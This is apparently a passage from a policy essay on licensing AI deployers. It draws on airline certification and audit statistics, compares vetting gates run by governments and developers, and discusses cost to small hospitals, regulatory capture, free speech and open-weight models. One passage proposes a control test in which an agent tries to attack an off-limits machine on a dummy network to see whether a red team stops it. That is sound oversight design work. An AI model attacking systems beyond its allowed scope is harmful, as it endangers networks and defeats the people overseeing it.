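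The second and third approvals depend on watching people work. An inspector can see whether an airline's crews follow its manual on a test flight, and an examiner can simulate an engine failure without warning, which is close to planting errors in a hospital's AI output. An AI regulator would find it harder to copy the rest. Aircraft designs change slowly, but a developer may replace its model several times a year, and a new model can make different mistakes. The FAA also oversees far fewer airlines than there are organizations using AI.

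Aviation also has a voluntary audit on top of the government's certificate. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, keeps a register of airlines that have passed its safety audit, which covers areas such as maintenance, flight operations and management. By IATA's figures for 2024, registered airlines had 0.92 accidents per million flights, compared with 1.70 for the others. There were 46 accidents in about 40.6 million flights worldwide, which implies that roughly 27 involved registered airlines and 19 involved others. With so few accidents, the true rate for unregistered airlines could plausibly be from about the same as the rate for registered airlines to 3.3 times as high.

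Part of the gap surely comes from differences between the airlines rather than from the audit itself. IATA requires its members, which include most of the world's large international airlines, to pass the audit. Unregistered airlines are more often small, and more of them fly propeller aircraft to short runways in countries with weak regulators. A better study would compare accidents among airlines with similar aircraft and routes, or follow each airline from several years before its first audit.

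A passenger choosing between two otherwise similar airlines could still reasonably prefer the registered one. But using the register as a gate, by grounding every unregistered airline, would have removed about 11 million flights in 2024, over a quarter of the world's total. If registered airlines had flown all of those flights instead, at their usual accident rate, there would have been only about nine fewer accidents, and most accidents aren't fatal (seven of the 46 that year were).

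### How the entry tests compare

The earlier evidence favors site tests, planted errors and outside scans over questionnaires, training records and general certificates, but few proposed or existing gates use the measures it favors.

| Gate | Evidence required before entry | Does an assessor watch the applicant use the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration under the FRONTIER Act | Names, owners and contacts | No |
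| AI driver's license | A course and an exam | No |
| Anthropic's Red Team Access | Identity, purpose, stated controls, and certificates or past work | No |
| OpenAI's biology programs | Identity, purpose and stated controls | No |
| EU rights assessment | A document, with no approval needed | No |
| US airline certificate | Manuals, staff qualifications and test flights | Yes |

Anthropic and OpenAI could add a practical test without inspecting thousands of offices. For Red Team applicants, the developer could set up a dummy network, tell the team which machines it may attack, and arrange for the agent to try to attack one that is off limits. The developer would record whether the team stops the agent and how long that takes. If good teams stop 90% of such attempts and poor ones stop half, ten attempts with a pass mark of eight would separate them quite well, as in the earlier example of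 the two clinics. The test would take perhaps a day and could run online. Teams would be on guard during the test, so the developer should repeat a few attempts on the dummy network later, without warning.

Hospitals and schools need different checks, because the danger there is seldom an agent attacking the wrong machine. A regulator could ask a hospital for an on-site test of its sepsis alarm and for records of who answered past alerts. The regulator would learn more from these than from a rights assessment or a literacy certificate, though neither the test nor the records have yet been shown to predict deaths.

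### Small organizations and established companies

Assessments would cost small deployers the most relative to their size. A Joint Commission inspection cost $18,000 on average in 2015. At that price, an assessment would cost a hospital network with a million patient visits a year about two cents per visit, and a clinic with 5,000 visits $3.60 per visit. Small and rural hospitals already check their AI less often, so a strict gate would most affect patients who have the fewest alternatives.

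Graded access is one way to avoid shutting out users who can't pass organizational vetting. Individuals can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access with a photo ID, and a rejected organization can still use the generally available models. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate route for academic laboratories at US universities, which may lack a corporate compliance department. Graded access works only if the lower tiers are useful. A biologist who needs to ask about viruses gains little from a general model that routes such questions to a weaker one.

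Shared services may help more. Under Anthropic's rules, a vetted security firm can use Claude to do work for a customer who receives only the finished report and never prompts the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that security companies would build the model into products their customers already use. A rural hospital could then have its network checked without being vetted itself. If one firm serves 200 hospitals, an assessor has one organization to examine instead of 200 and can do it properly. But one bad firm could harm all 200, and each hospital still has to fix the flaws the firm finds. Shared services also suit security scans better than sepsis alarms, which require someone at the bedside.

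A related worry is that licenses protect the companies that already have them. Tom Wheeler makes this argument in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), drawing on his experience as chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. In his account, broadcasting licenses were supposed to promote competition and fairness, but the industry gradually got those obligations weakened and kept the exclusive rights. He would rather set standards for everyone, based on a product's effects. The FCC did this for Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gave off radio signals, by limiting the interference it could cause without regulating how the manufacturer built it.

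Wheeler was writing about licenses for developers, and the argument is strongest there because OpenAI's chief executive had asked Congress for them. Unlike a broadcasting license, a deployer license needn't limit the number of holders, but it could still keep newcomers out. For example, Anthropic's rule that a small testing firm must be at least a year old would exclude a new firm founded by excellent hackers, unless it had another accepted credential, such as recent credit for discovering a software flaw.

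Vetting by developers creates a different conflict of interest. A developer earns money from each customer it approves, and it might prefer not to approve a competitor. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI considers, among other things, whether an applicant can strengthen the wider cybersecurity field, which is a matter of opinion. An outside body that heard appeals and rechecked a random sample of approvals would address both problems, though it would slow vetting somewhat.

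### Free speech and open models

In the United States, requiring a government license to use a language model could violate the First Amendment, because courts are very suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they speak. In the 1990s, the government required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a license before publishing encryption code online. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that this was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

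A license for everyone who writes or does research with a chatbot would face the same objection. A rule that a hospital must test its sepsis alarm should be much less vulnerable to it, because the rule governs how the hospital treats patients. Services such as automated legal or financial advice fall between these two cases. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court let a man publish investment newsletters although regulators had revoked his registration as an adviser. The Court relied on the statute's exemption for publishers and distinguished general publications from advice tailored to a client. Much of what a chatbot produces is tailored, which might make it easier to regulate, but the courts haven't settled the question.

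The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so Anthropic can turn away a customer whom a public licensing office would have to accept. The distinction is less clear for its highest tier, Specialized Access, which covers attacks on systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews each application for that tier with the US government. If officials in effect chose the customers, a rejected applicant might argue that the government had refused them.

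Models with downloadable weights are the hardest problem for any gate that a developer runs, since nobody has to apply to use them. Wheeler compares them to pirate radio. While he was at the FCC, the agency shut down a station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter hidden in a Brooklyn attic. The comparison may understate the difficulty, because inspectors can trace a pirate station's broadcast, while someone running a model on a private computer emits no such signal.

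Open models undermine gates against malicious users far more than gates against careless institutions. A hospital can't hide the way a hacker can, because it has an address, a license to treat patients and an insurer. A law that bases duties on how AI is used, as the EU's does, applies to the hospital whether it rents a model from OpenAI or downloads one for free. But if the hospital runs a downloaded model, no developer keeps logs that could serve as evidence of what the model did, so a regulator would have to require the hospital to keep its own.
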